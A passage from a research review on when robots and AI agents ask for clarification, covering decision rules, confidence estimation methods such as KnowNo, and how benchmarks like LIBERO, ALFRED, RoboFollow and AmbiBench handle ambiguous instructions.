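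Humans succeeded only 30% of the time at Level 4 of HandMeThat, and they weren't allowed to ask questions. HandMeThat can let the robot question the simulated person, but Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum left this option off when testing people, to make the comparison fair to the learning models of the time, which couldn't use it. With p = 0.3 and no harm from errors, the rule is to ask if the penalty for a question is below 0.7. Even at Level 2, where people succeeded 80% of the time, asking is worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.2.

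Inference can also help when the robot hasn't heard the words properly. In *SIFToM*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot spoken instructions distorted by noise, accents or mispronunciation. If it couldn't tell "tomato" from "potato" but could see the person making a salad, it inferred "tomato". It identified the right task in 74% of trials, compared with 64% for a standard speech recogniser and 80% for human listeners. Despite this improvement, it still misunderstood about one request in four, and a question as short as "Tomato?" takes very little effort to ask or answer.

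### What inference can't settle

The Level 4 requests show one limit of inference. Suppose someone packing a picnic needs one more piece of fruit, and there are apples and bananas in the fridge. The robot can infer from watching them pack that they want fruit, but either kind would complete the picnic. They may want an apple today without having done anything that shows it. A better model of human behaviour can estimate how many people prefer apples, but it can't determine which fruit this person wants.

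A robot that doesn't yet know its owner's habits can ask once and remember the answer. The question is therefore less of a burden than the simple rule implies, since the rule assigns the whole burden to a single errand.

The other limit is the harm from a mistake. Inference may be right nearly every time and still be a bad policy if the rare errors do enough harm. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Most people would infer that the speaker means the plastic bowl, but the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. If L is 50, a robot that is 99% sure should still ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.51.

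If nobody is there to answer, the robot can also do nothing. At 95% confidence and L = 50, acting has an expected value of −1.55, so leaving the bowl on the counter is better.

Choosing L is harder. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that there is no obvious common scale for a few wasted seconds and a broken door, and the rule doesn't include one. Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary questions are acceptable to avoid one fire.

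Before asking, the robot should use the scene, the person's actions and anything it remembers to raise p as far as it can with little effort, then apply the rule to whatever doubt remains. Min and colleagues could accept this, since they acknowledge that some questions are necessary. The rule is hard to apply in practice because the robot needs to know p.

### How an agent can estimate its chances

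An influential early method is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
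2. The model chooses among the letters, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. Before the robot goes into use, researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example, they calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
4. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off according to the success rate they want. For 85%, the basic formula takes the 341st of the 400 scores, counting from the lowest. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter setting, so that the guarantee is 99% certain to hold for their particular set of examples.)
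5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If it gives the three cups confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, it keeps all three and asks. If it gives the blue cup 0.9, it keeps only that cup and acts.

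The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from the model's actual record. With a worse model, the robot asks more often. In a kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases and completed 76% of tasks, compared with 51% when it never asked. In a version without the physical robot, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5 raised the rate of asking to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed about the same.

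The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, the description of the scene is right, the robot can carry out its plan, and the person answers truthfully. The method also sets one success rate for all situations, so it doesn't ask more readily about a bowl that might start a fire than about a choice of soft drink. Pathak and Krishna similarly point out that KnowNo guarantees coverage but doesn't minimise cost.

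Using a model's confidence directly is riskier, and results on AmbiK's kitchen tasks also show that it is a poor guide to ambiguity. When Pathak and Krishna asked six open vision-language models to diagnose robot failures from camera images, the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they examined more closely, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list of answers to the beginning cut refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also did not ask less when the penalty for asking was four times as high. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often a model is right on each type of problem and using that figure as p. This estimate is crude because it treats all problems of the same type alike, but it is based on the model's actual performance. The relevant p is the agent's own, so a weak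 robot may do well to ask even about a clear instruction.

More recent methods estimate the value of a question directly. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that predicts how much each question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking and asks the best one if the result is positive. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by having a language model list several things the user might want, simulate the user's answer in each case and score what the agent would then do. They tested the method on ADAPT, a text simulation of household cooking in which users have hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When their agent had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask, which satisfied 44%.

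*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns the value of asking from experience. During training, a conversation with a simulated user is continued several times from the same point. In some runs, the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as normal. The user's hidden goal is the same in every run, so the difference between the average scores measures the question's value. A second, smaller model learns to predict that difference. In the finished system, this model triggers a question only when its prediction is above zero, though the agent can still ask other questions on its own. In the simple rule, the predicted difference is (1 − p)(1 + L) − c, but the method does not need to estimate p or L separately.

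Measuring the result also accounts for informative questions that don't help. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a travel assistant is choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the assistant something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, while asking when the user needs to arrive might. The value of a question also changes as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them, so Huang and colleagues keep measuring it during training. When they stopped updating the predictions early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

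With a small language model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. On travel planning it reached 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, though in some other settings the lead was under two points. All ten settings involve text agents with simulated users. Applying the method to a robot would require replaying the same moment many times with the same person wanting the same thing. This is possible in a simulator but rarely possible in a real kitchen, where some actions, such as pouring away tea, can't be undone.

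## How datasets come to contain almost no ambiguity

A method for deciding when to ask is useful only if some instructions leave the agent in doubt, and in most robot datasets hardly any do. This is largely a side effect of how researchers create the instructions and goals. They produce the two to match each other, or have someone write the instruction to fit a recording of the finished task. A person in a kitchen, by contrast, starts with a goal and often describes it in too few words.

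### Sentences made to match a goal

Liu and colleagues took LIBERO's sentence templates from Ego4D, a large collection of videos of everyday activities with written descriptions, and fitted a scene and a goal to each sentence. The wording therefore has some basis in real behaviour, but it doesn't come from a person making a request, who might forget that there are two bowls or assume that the listener remembers what happened yesterday.

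Each scene in LIBERO-Spatial has two identical bowls, and every task is to put one of them on a plate. A person might well say only "the bowl", but LIBERO's instructions include the location of the right one because the suite tests spatial knowledge.

The task descriptions work much like labels. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave their robot-control models either a numerical encoding of the task description or an encoding of the task's ID, and the models did no better with the descriptions. This is unsurprising if each description identifies one task and the model has been trained on all of them.

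### From a plan to a potato

People wrote ALFRED's instructions, which could have made them more ambiguous, but Shridhar and colleagues had already fixed each goal. Each goal combined a task type, object, destination and room, such as heating a potato and putting it on a counter top in a particular kitchen. A planning program with complete knowledge of the room then worked out the actions. The researchers discarded the attempt if the program found no plan or an action failed. They collected three demonstrations for each of 2,685 combinations, or 8,055 in all.

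Paid workers then watched a video of each demonstration, with coloured bars marking its stages. They told a "smart robot" how to do what the video showed, writing an instruction for each stage and a sentence summing up the goal. At least three workers wrote such a directive for each demonstration, making 25,743 in total.

A worker who has watched the video knows which knife the agent picked up and where it put the potato. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) compares the three directives for one potato demonstration. The first worker mentions "the yellow-handled knife", the second "the knife", and the third the knife "in between the lettuce and the apple". The workers describe the same table as round with a tablecloth, just as a table, or as gray. The wording varies a good deal, but all three directives have the robot slice the potato, cook a slice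 in the microwave and put it on the counter.

Somebody who writes directions from a video may forget that the reader hasn't seen which knife is meant, and write "the knife" when several are in view. Shridhar and colleagues added a check in which at least two other workers read the three directives without the video. These workers decided whether all three described the same actions and, if not, which was the most different. If a majority chose the same directive, the researchers removed it and had another worker write a replacement. The rejected directives typically named the wrong object, such as "egg" instead of "potato", or the wrong direction.

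This is sensible quality control, since a robot can't learn much about handling potatoes from an instruction about eggs. But disagreement between people who have seen the same room is also one of the few signs that something in it is easy to confuse, and the filter treats all such disagreement as error. The filter is also poor at detecting ambiguity because the validators couldn't see the scene. They couldn't tell whether "the knife" fitted two knives, so an ambiguous phrase that all three workers used would pass. Small errors got through as well. In the potato example, the first worker tells the robot to face the counter and "put knife down on the table", while the other two say to put the knife on the counter.

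That slip doesn't affect the score, because the stored goal doesn't include where the knife ends up. It also omits the blue plate, although two of the workers told the robot to put the potato in front of it. The check is looser than the instructions and accepts any heated potato slice on any counter top. If a directive leaves open which of two potatoes to slice, either one passes, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the result.

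Shridhar and colleagues also had five people use a keyboard and mouse to attempt 100 directives in unfamiliar rooms. They succeeded on 91%, which shows that the directives nearly always contain enough information to pass the check. Some may still be ambiguous, because a person who slices the wrong potato also passes.

### Repetitive wording and clear meaning

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, January 2026) audits the language in five datasets used to train or test VLAs, and compares them with ALFRED and with SCOUT, a collection of conversations in which people direct a robot. The table gives the number of distinct sentences, their share of all sentences in the dataset, and the number of distinct words.

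| Dataset | Distinct sentences | Share of all sentences | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.7% | 79 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.8% | 928 |
| SCOUT | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |

In all five VLA datasets, fewer than 2% of the instructions are unique. RT-1 has only 577 distinct commands, such as "move sponge near orange can". Negation, as in "not the blue one", appears in fewer than 1% of commands across the robot datasets, and conditionals are similarly rare.

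These percentages overstate the problem. Wanna and colleagues attribute most of the repetition to pairing one command with many recordings. LIBERO, for example, has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, so even if every task had its own sentence, only 2% of the 6,500 instructions would be distinct. For RT-1, Wanna and colleagues count 3.7 million sentences, far more than its 130,000 recorded runs, so they must be counting the same instruction many times within a run. Counting it once per run would raise the share of distinct instructions to only about 0.4%.

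How often a command appears in a dataset also doesn't determine whether it is ambiguous. "Move sponge near orange can" is clear when there is one sponge on the table and ambiguous when there are two. The potato directives show that wording can vary widely while the goal stays fixed. SCOUT has the most spontaneous language of the robot datasets but a much smaller share of distinct sentences than ALFRED, probably because people directing a robot often repeat short commands like "stop". Wanna and colleagues studied only the text of the commands, not the scenes, so they could not determine how many commands were ambiguous.

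The audit does show that the language is narrow. Its 49 words are mostly names of objects, colours, places and simple actions, which leaves little room for ambiguous phrases such as "the usual one" or "deal with the cup". Measuring how often an instruction could refer to more than one object, such as when two sponges share a table, requires looking at the scenes.

### Counting the tasks in a scene

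Robot demonstrations usually come from an operator who repeats one task many times in a fixed scene. *LangForce* argues that this practice makes instructions predictable from the image alone. If the robot opens the cabinet in every recording that contains one, the instruction "open the cabinet" adds no information. The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, a VLA that never received an instruction succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for one that did.

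Guo and colleagues, who introduced the RoboFollow benchmark in September 2026, measure this with scene entropy, the number of bits of doubt about the task that remain when one sees the scene but not the instruction. They sort a dataset's tasks into groups that share the same starting scene. Random shifts in position and differently worded versions of one instruction don't create new groups or tasks. Write T for the task and S for the scene. If each task has the same number of demonstrations, then

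H(T | S) = Σ (Kₛ / K) log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks in scene group s and K is the total number of tasks. A group with one task contributes nothing, because log₂ 1 is 0.

RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six groups, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. (The paper's main text lists one group of 16 too many, but its appendix has the numbers that add up to 75.) The four large groups contain 64 tasks and 4 bits of doubt each, so

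H(T | S) = (64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.807 + (4/75) × 2 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits

Guo and colleagues calculate the same quantity for four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. The table lists their figures beside the success rates LangForce reports for a model with no instruction and for the full model.

| LIBERO suite | Scene entropy | Success without instruction | Success with instruction |
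|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 bits | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 0 bits | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 0.200 bits | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 3.322 bits | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The average of the four entropies is 0.880 bits, and nearly all of it comes from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene and so have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.322 bits. A model that guesses among ten tasks should succeed about one time in ten, as the model without instructions did. The 0.2 bits for LIBERO-Long mean that two of its ten tasks share a scene and the other eight each have their own.

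Low scene entropy lets a model ignore the instruction, but some models do so more than others. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that scores 97.1% on LIBERO, did about as well on the object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a similar swap on the same suite. The robot did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

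Models can also succeed without understanding the words if they have time to try several things. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested models on VIMA-Bench, whose instructions mix template sentences with pictures of objects. Replacing the words with gibberish lowered the scores, but they stayed above chance. Even with no instruction, the models completed some tasks, and they completed more when they had time to recover from mistakes.

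### What RoboFollow tests

RoboFollow's high scene entropy forces a robot to use the instruction. A typical scene has several similar blocks on a table among coloured balls and a cylinder, and a typical instruction names an arm and has the robot lift "the block to the right of the red ball". Other scenes involve properties such as colour and size, routes to follow or avoid, and simple logic such as "if A then do B else do C". Guo and colleagues trained nine robot models on 3,750 demonstrations, 50 for each task, and tested them at four levels:

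- L0 uses the scenes and instructions from training.
- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps some objects. If the red ball has moved, so has the block to the right of it.
- L2 keeps the scene but combines familiar words in a new way, such as "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
- L3 changes both.

The training data includes all the movements needed at the later levels, so a robot can't fail simply because it never learned to reach a particular spot. Guo and colleagues also score intent separately from execution, so a robot earns intent points for going after the right object or taking the right route, even if it then carries out the movement badly. The table shows intent scores averaged over the four kinds of scene.

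| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| ACoT-VLA | 92.7% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| π0 | 93.6% | 43.5% | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 14.9% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% |

An empty instruction reduces π0.5's score on familiar episodes from 92.1% to 14.9%, so the scenes do require language. But the good scores at L0 depend heavily on memory. In the scenes about spatial relations, π0's intent score falls from 98.2% to zero when the objects swap places, as one would expect if it had learned where to reach but not what "to the right of" means. OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% on LIBERO, but here it does hardly better with instructions than π0.5 does without them. Language may not be the whole problem, since OpenVLA-OFT never mastered even the training episodes.

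Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on the scenes about object properties. Qwen3-VL, a stronger vision-language model, answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the language component of the fine-tuned π0.5 answered 3. Yet a robot model built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of only 6.3% at L1, and training with LangForce's method gave the same score. Doubling the number of demonstrations for π0.5 raised its scores but left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 56 points. On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, though the two sets of instructions weren't matched for difficulty. Guo and colleagues did not test training on a wider range of layouts, which might help more.

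Guo and colleagues constructed every split to preserve "linguistic clarity". Where either arm could do the task, the instruction specifies which one to use. Each episode has several possible tasks before the robot reads the instruction and only one afterwards. A robot that picks up the wrong block at L1 has therefore misunderstood a clear instruction, and its error doesn't show whether it would ask for clarification of an ambiguous one.

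### A ceiling on ambiguity

Scene entropy does limit how much ambiguity a dataset can contain. Using the entropy measure of ambiguity from earlier, with the benchmark's task T as the goal and I as the instruction, the doubt that remains after the robot has read the instruction is H(T | S, I). The difference between H(T | S) and H(T | S, I) is the information that the instruction adds about the task, which can't be negative on average. So

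H(T | S, I) ≤ H(T | S)

Instructions reduce uncertainty on average, but a particular instruction can increase it. Suppose the task in some scene involves the bowl in 90% of episodes, the cup in 5% and the mug in 5%. Before any instruction, the entropy is 0.57 bits. The instruction "not the bowl" raises it to 1 bit, but fits only 10% of episodes. If the instruction in the other 90% is "the bowl", which leaves no uncertainty, the average entropy after the instruction is 0.1 bits.

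Making the instructions in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object less clear is not enough to test whether a trained agent asks for clarification. If the instruction for a two-bowl scene became "put the bowl on the plate", an agent trained on the suite could still pick the correct bowl, because only one task goes with that layout. A robot with no experience of LIBERO would have reason to ask, since a person could want either bowl moved. To create ambiguity for a trained agent, a designer has to add tasks to the scene as well as remove words from the instruction.

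RoboFollow's default spatial scene has 16 tasks, so an instruction could leave at most 4 bits of uncertainty about which task is meant. "Use your left arm to pick up the block" would fit two of these tasks and leave 1 bit. "Pick up the block" would fit four and leave 2 bits, though two of the four tasks differ only in which arm the robot uses. The actual instructions leave no uncertainty because they include the words that tell the tasks apart. A high maximum makes an ambiguity test possible, but it doesn't show that the dataset contains ambiguity.

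ALFRED probably has a fairly high ceiling too, though Guo and colleagues don't calculate one. Shridhar and colleagues varied the combinations of object, task and room, partly so that an agent couldn't do well by ignoring the instruction and always doing a room's most common task.

### Reasons for keeping instructions clear

Designers have good reasons for these choices. Automatic scoring is easy when each task has a single stored goal. If an instruction is ambiguous, the designer also has to decide which of several outcomes the imaginary person wanted, and provide a person or program to answer if the robot asks.

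Answering a robot's questions also makes a test harder to repeat. ALFRED's demonstrations replay identically in the simulator, and Shridhar and colleagues replayed them to confirm that a perfect agent could reproduce each one. If two laboratories use different people or language models to answer questions, their robots no longer face the same test.

Clear instructions also help researchers work out why a robot failed. For example, Liu and colleagues note that a robot told to put ketchup next to a plate in a basket might fail to recognise the ketchup, to locate the basket, or to place the bottle. They designed their first three suites to separate these kinds of knowledge because they wanted to study how robots learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. An unclear instruction would have added another possible cause of failure. RoboFollow uses simple objects and familiar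 movements for a similar reason, so that poor manipulation isn't mistaken for poor comprehension.

Datasets also lack ambiguity for practical reasons. Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that props cost money and that each new task takes time to train, so physical datasets tend to have few objects. Early agents were also too weak for testing whether they asked good questions to be worthwhile. When ALFRED appeared, its best baseline completed 4.0% of test tasks in familiar rooms and at most 0.5% in unfamiliar ones. By 2022, according to Deitke and colleagues, the best agent completed 40% in familiar rooms and 36% in unfamiliar ones. Weak performance is largely no longer a reason to leave ambiguity out of LIBERO, where strong VLAs succeed almost every time.

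Newer versions of LIBERO are harder in other ways. Fei and colleagues vary factors such as the camera angle, lighting, robot position and wording. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* also reports results on LIBERO-Pro, which includes unseen tasks in familiar scenes and reworded instructions. These changes expose memorised behaviour, but they aren't meant to make the person's request ambiguous.

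### Isn't ALFRED already underspecified?

Shridhar and colleagues describe the language in their ALFRED benchmark as "underspecified", and Deitke and colleagues repeat the description. If they are right, a widely used benchmark already contains the kind of instruction that, according to this argument, is missing.

Much of the disagreement is about what "ambiguous" means. Shridhar and colleagues apply the word in particular to goal sentences given without their step-by-step instructions. "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" doesn't mention the knife, the microwave or the route through the kitchen. An agent has to work these out, and a baseline trained on goal sentences alone completed almost no tasks. But the sentence does state what the result should be, so by the definition used here it is brief and clear, like the shortened instructions in VagueBench.

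Some directives do seem to leave the goal ambiguous. In one demonstration, the agent moves a watch from beside a television to a coffee table. Two workers describe the goal as moving the watch to the coffee table, but the third writes "Put a watch on a table." The same worker describes the watch's starting place as "the table with the TV on it", so the goal, read literally, is already met before the agent moves. The step-by-step instructions name the coffee table, but an agent given only the goal sentence would have good reason to ask which table.

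ALFRED can't reward an agent for asking for clarification, since its agents can't speak and have nobody to ask. The dataset also doesn't label which directives are ambiguous, so a failure caused by choosing the wrong table looks the same as one caused by bad navigation. Researchers could find out how much ambiguity ALFRED contains by having people judge each directive together with its room, which the original validators never saw.

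## Why a score on clear instructions says nothing about asking

ALFRED's stray directive about the watch shows that real benchmarks only approximate the ideal case. The argument assumes that instructions are clear, that asking questions gains nothing when they are, and that the success rate records only how episodes end. Each assumption can be slightly false for a real benchmark, so it is worth checking how much of the conclusion still holds.

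### Why the two agents tie

When an agent has understood a clear instruction, its best guess about the goal is certain to be right (p = 1). Under the decision rule, it should then never ask, because a question would take time or effort without preventing a mistake.

Suppose an agent asks for clarification exactly when the rule favours asking. In a hundred kitchens with one cup each, it never asks, so an otherwise identical robot that cannot speak would make the same movements and get the same score.

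The tie depends on the agent understanding the instruction. The planners that Qu and colleagues tested on VagueBench often didn't understand even clear instructions, so asking might have raised their scores, but not because they had recognised an ambiguity. A designer can restore the tie by having the simulated user decline to help when the instruction is already complete.

### What the score leaves out

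Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, make a similar complaint about tests of coding agents. If a test rewards only correct results, an agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked.

Clear instructions can reveal unnecessary questions, such as "Which cup?" when there is only one, but only if the robot can ask questions and the benchmark counts them. The success rate alone doesn't reveal them, since a robot that asks before every movement can also finish every episode. Even counting questions doesn't separate a robot that asks exactly when it needs to from one that never asks, because neither asks anything when the instructions are clear.

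### Three ambiguous instructions in a hundred

Now suppose that 97 of 100 instructions are clear and the other 3 each have three equally likely targets. Both agents carry out every task flawlessly once they know the goal. The agent that never asks can expect

97 + 3 × ⅓ = 98 successes

An agent that asks for clarification exactly when it needs to would score 100 if someone answered its questions. Nobody answers them in the standard benchmarks, so it has to guess, and its expected score is 98, the same as that of the agent that only guesses.

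Even if someone can answer the agent's questions, the two-point gap is hard to detect. If the 100 episodes are a random sample from a large pool with the same mix, the standard error of the lower score is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100), or about 1.4 points. The agent that never asks would score 100 in about 13% of such tests.

Real agents also drop things. Let e be the share of tasks an agent can carry out once it knows the goal, a the share of instructions that are ambiguous, and k the number of equally likely targets. An agent that never asks then has an expected success rate of

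e × [1 − a(1 − 1/k)]

which in this example is 0.98e. If e is 0.9 for both agents, they can expect 88.2% and 90%, and it would take about 2,400 episodes per agent for that gap to reach two standard errors. Some groups come close to that number. Fifty episodes for each of 40 LIBERO tasks makes 2,000.

But more episodes wouldn't show where the gap came from. A robot that never asks but handles cups perfectly (e = 1) scores 98%, and so does a perfect asker with e = 0.98. To tell them apart, the designer would have to label the three ambiguous episodes and score them separately. On those, the robot that never asks would succeed a third of the time and the perfect asker 98% of the time.

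### When a capable agent can't ask

Real agents show much larger gaps when many of the instructions are ambiguous. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, tested agents that operate phone apps on 240 tasks in 25 apps. They began with a list of everything an imaginary user wanted, then wrote instructions at four levels by leaving out more and more of it. An order at McDonald's shows the levels:

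- Detailed: the instruction names the meal, the drink and the steps for ordering them.
- Standard: it asks for a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, but omits the steps.
- Incomplete: it asks for a Filet-O-Fish meal and doesn't mention the drink.
- Ambiguous: "Order a hamburger meal."

The last two are ambiguous in this report's terms because each leaves several orders open. Agents that were able to ask questions could put them to a simulated user, played by GPT-5, which knew the full list. On Detailed and Standard tasks, the user told the agent to decide for itself. A group of language models then judged from the record of each run whether the agent had met every requirement. Three experts annotated 100 runs and largely agreed with these judgements.

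The table gives success rates averaged over all the tasks, and the share of the missing information that each agent obtained by asking.

| Agent | Could it ask? | Success | Missing information obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy, with Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| AutoGLM | No | 35.4% | – |
| Fairy, with UI-TARS | Yes | 29.2% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS | Yes | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgentV2 | No | 20.4% | – |
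| AppAgent | No | 10.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 10.0% | 2.4% |

AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks but none of the Ambiguous ones. On Detailed tasks, it also carried out more of the key steps than Fairy (81.3% against 66.7%). But Fairy could ask for clarification, and with Gemini 3 Flash it completed 26.2% of the Incomplete tasks, more than the agents that followed complete instructions better. Some agents met many of a user's requirements by guessing but still had a success rate of zero, so partial credit would have hidden their failure to complete the tasks.

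AutoGLM had no way to ask questions in Sun and colleagues' set-up, although they describe it as unwilling to interact. Its zero therefore isn't evidence of poor judgement about when to ask. Qwen3-VL is a better example of poor judgement, since it could ask and hardly ever did, though it was also weak at the tasks themselves.

The test is also designed so that an agent that accepts an app's default always fails. If the default drink is Coke, for example, the imaginary user wants Coke Zero. This stops agents from succeeding by luck, but real users often want the default, and for them a guess would do better. The same rule affects a follow-up experiment. Sun and colleagues reran the Incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, this time with questions switched off, and success fell from 100% to 0%. A steep fall was almost inevitable, because they had chosen only tasks that Fairy completed when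 it could ask, and the defaults were wrong by design.

AmbiBench's percentages also don't transfer to robots, because it tests agents on phones. An app lists its drinks on the screen, whereas a robot has to find the cups and recognise them as alternatives before it can know there is anything to ask. A robot can sometimes settle its doubt by looking around, and it can do damage that is harder to undo than a wrong lunch order. But the counterexample still applies to robots, since an agent can be good at following complete instructions and unable to do anything useful with incomplete ones. An ordinary VLA is in much the same position as AutoGLM, because it has no way to ask.

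### Benchmarks that never claimed to test asking

LIBERO and RoboFollow have other purposes and don't present their scores as measures of conversation, so it would be unfair to blame them for not measuring it. The argument is about what other people can infer from those scores.

People may use such numbers to decide whether to trust a robot. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a study that asked participants how they would feel about a robot attempting tasks in their home. In the sample task, pouring corn, the robot's own estimate was that it would succeed 8 times out of 10. Participants also learned that it had succeeded at a similar task, pouring milk, 3 times out of 5, and had once knocked over the carton. This information helps people judge whether the robot will make a mess, but not whether it would ask which carton to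 use if there were two.

Developers use benchmark scores as targets, and skills outside the target may not improve. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents on questions that fit both an obscure answer and a famous one, with a simulated user who could clarify which was meant. Over 15 months, the best results on BrowseComp, a search benchmark with complete questions, rose from about 10% to 70%, while accuracy on the ambiguous questions stayed between 6% and 14%. This doesn't prove that the choice of target caused the difference, because asking may be harder to improve. But even in Ask-to-Act, a simulated household task with ambiguous instructions, agents rewarded only for success asked no questions.

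### Competence as a precondition

A low score on clear instructions shows that a robot would also do poorly on ambiguous ones, even if it asked perfect questions, because a robot that can't lift a cup gains nothing from learning which cup to lift. A high score shows that the robot could do well on ambiguous instructions if it knew what was meant, but it doesn't show how well the robot would actually do.

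Trinh and colleagues measured the difference directly. They took 300 database and software tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, so that an agent had to recover all of them to pass. The agent could ask questions of a program that played a knowledgeable colleague. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
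|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The two GPT models tied on database tasks when they had full information, but GPT-5.4 solved three times as many as the other when they had to ask. They also tied on software tasks with full information, but GPT-5.4 solved one fewer task out of 150 when they had to ask. Gemini led on software tasks by more than 15 points with full information but fell behind Claude when it had to ask.

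On the database tasks, however, the models that scored higher with full information also did better when they had to ask. General ability may improve both skills, in which case a high score on clear instructions would be weak, indirect evidence of an ability to ask. Four models are too few to settle this, and researchers could establish the correlation only by running tests that require questions.

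*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) found a clearer reversal among newer models. Huang and colleagues wrote 48 computer tasks, each with one complete version and six underspecified ones, and ran every version with five models. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete tasks and the lowest on underspecified ones. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues rescored every run that included a question, using the same system's success rate on the complete task. The average ranking of the models didn't change.

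### What language models bring from text

The language models inside VLAs learned from text in which people often ask each other what they mean, so a robot might be able to ask for clarification without any special training. Only tests of conversation could show this, because the robot's LIBERO score would be the same whether or not it could ask. The evidence from chat models is discouraging, at least for older ones.

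Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people in real conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave the model the conversation so far and had it write its own next message. In one example, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?", whereas the model congratulates her on the responsibility.

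A classifier counted three kinds of message that help people check or show understanding: clarification requests, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain them. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%. In the emotional support and donation conversations, the model never asked for clarification.

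Part of the cause seems to be preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that raters favour. As this training went on, an open model's choices of when to clarify, follow up or acknowledge matched people's less and less. In the training data, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary raised its rate of clarification requests in the emotional support conversations from zero to 1.2%, but their placement matched people's slightly less than chance would predict. It also asked follow-up questions far more often than the human supporters did.

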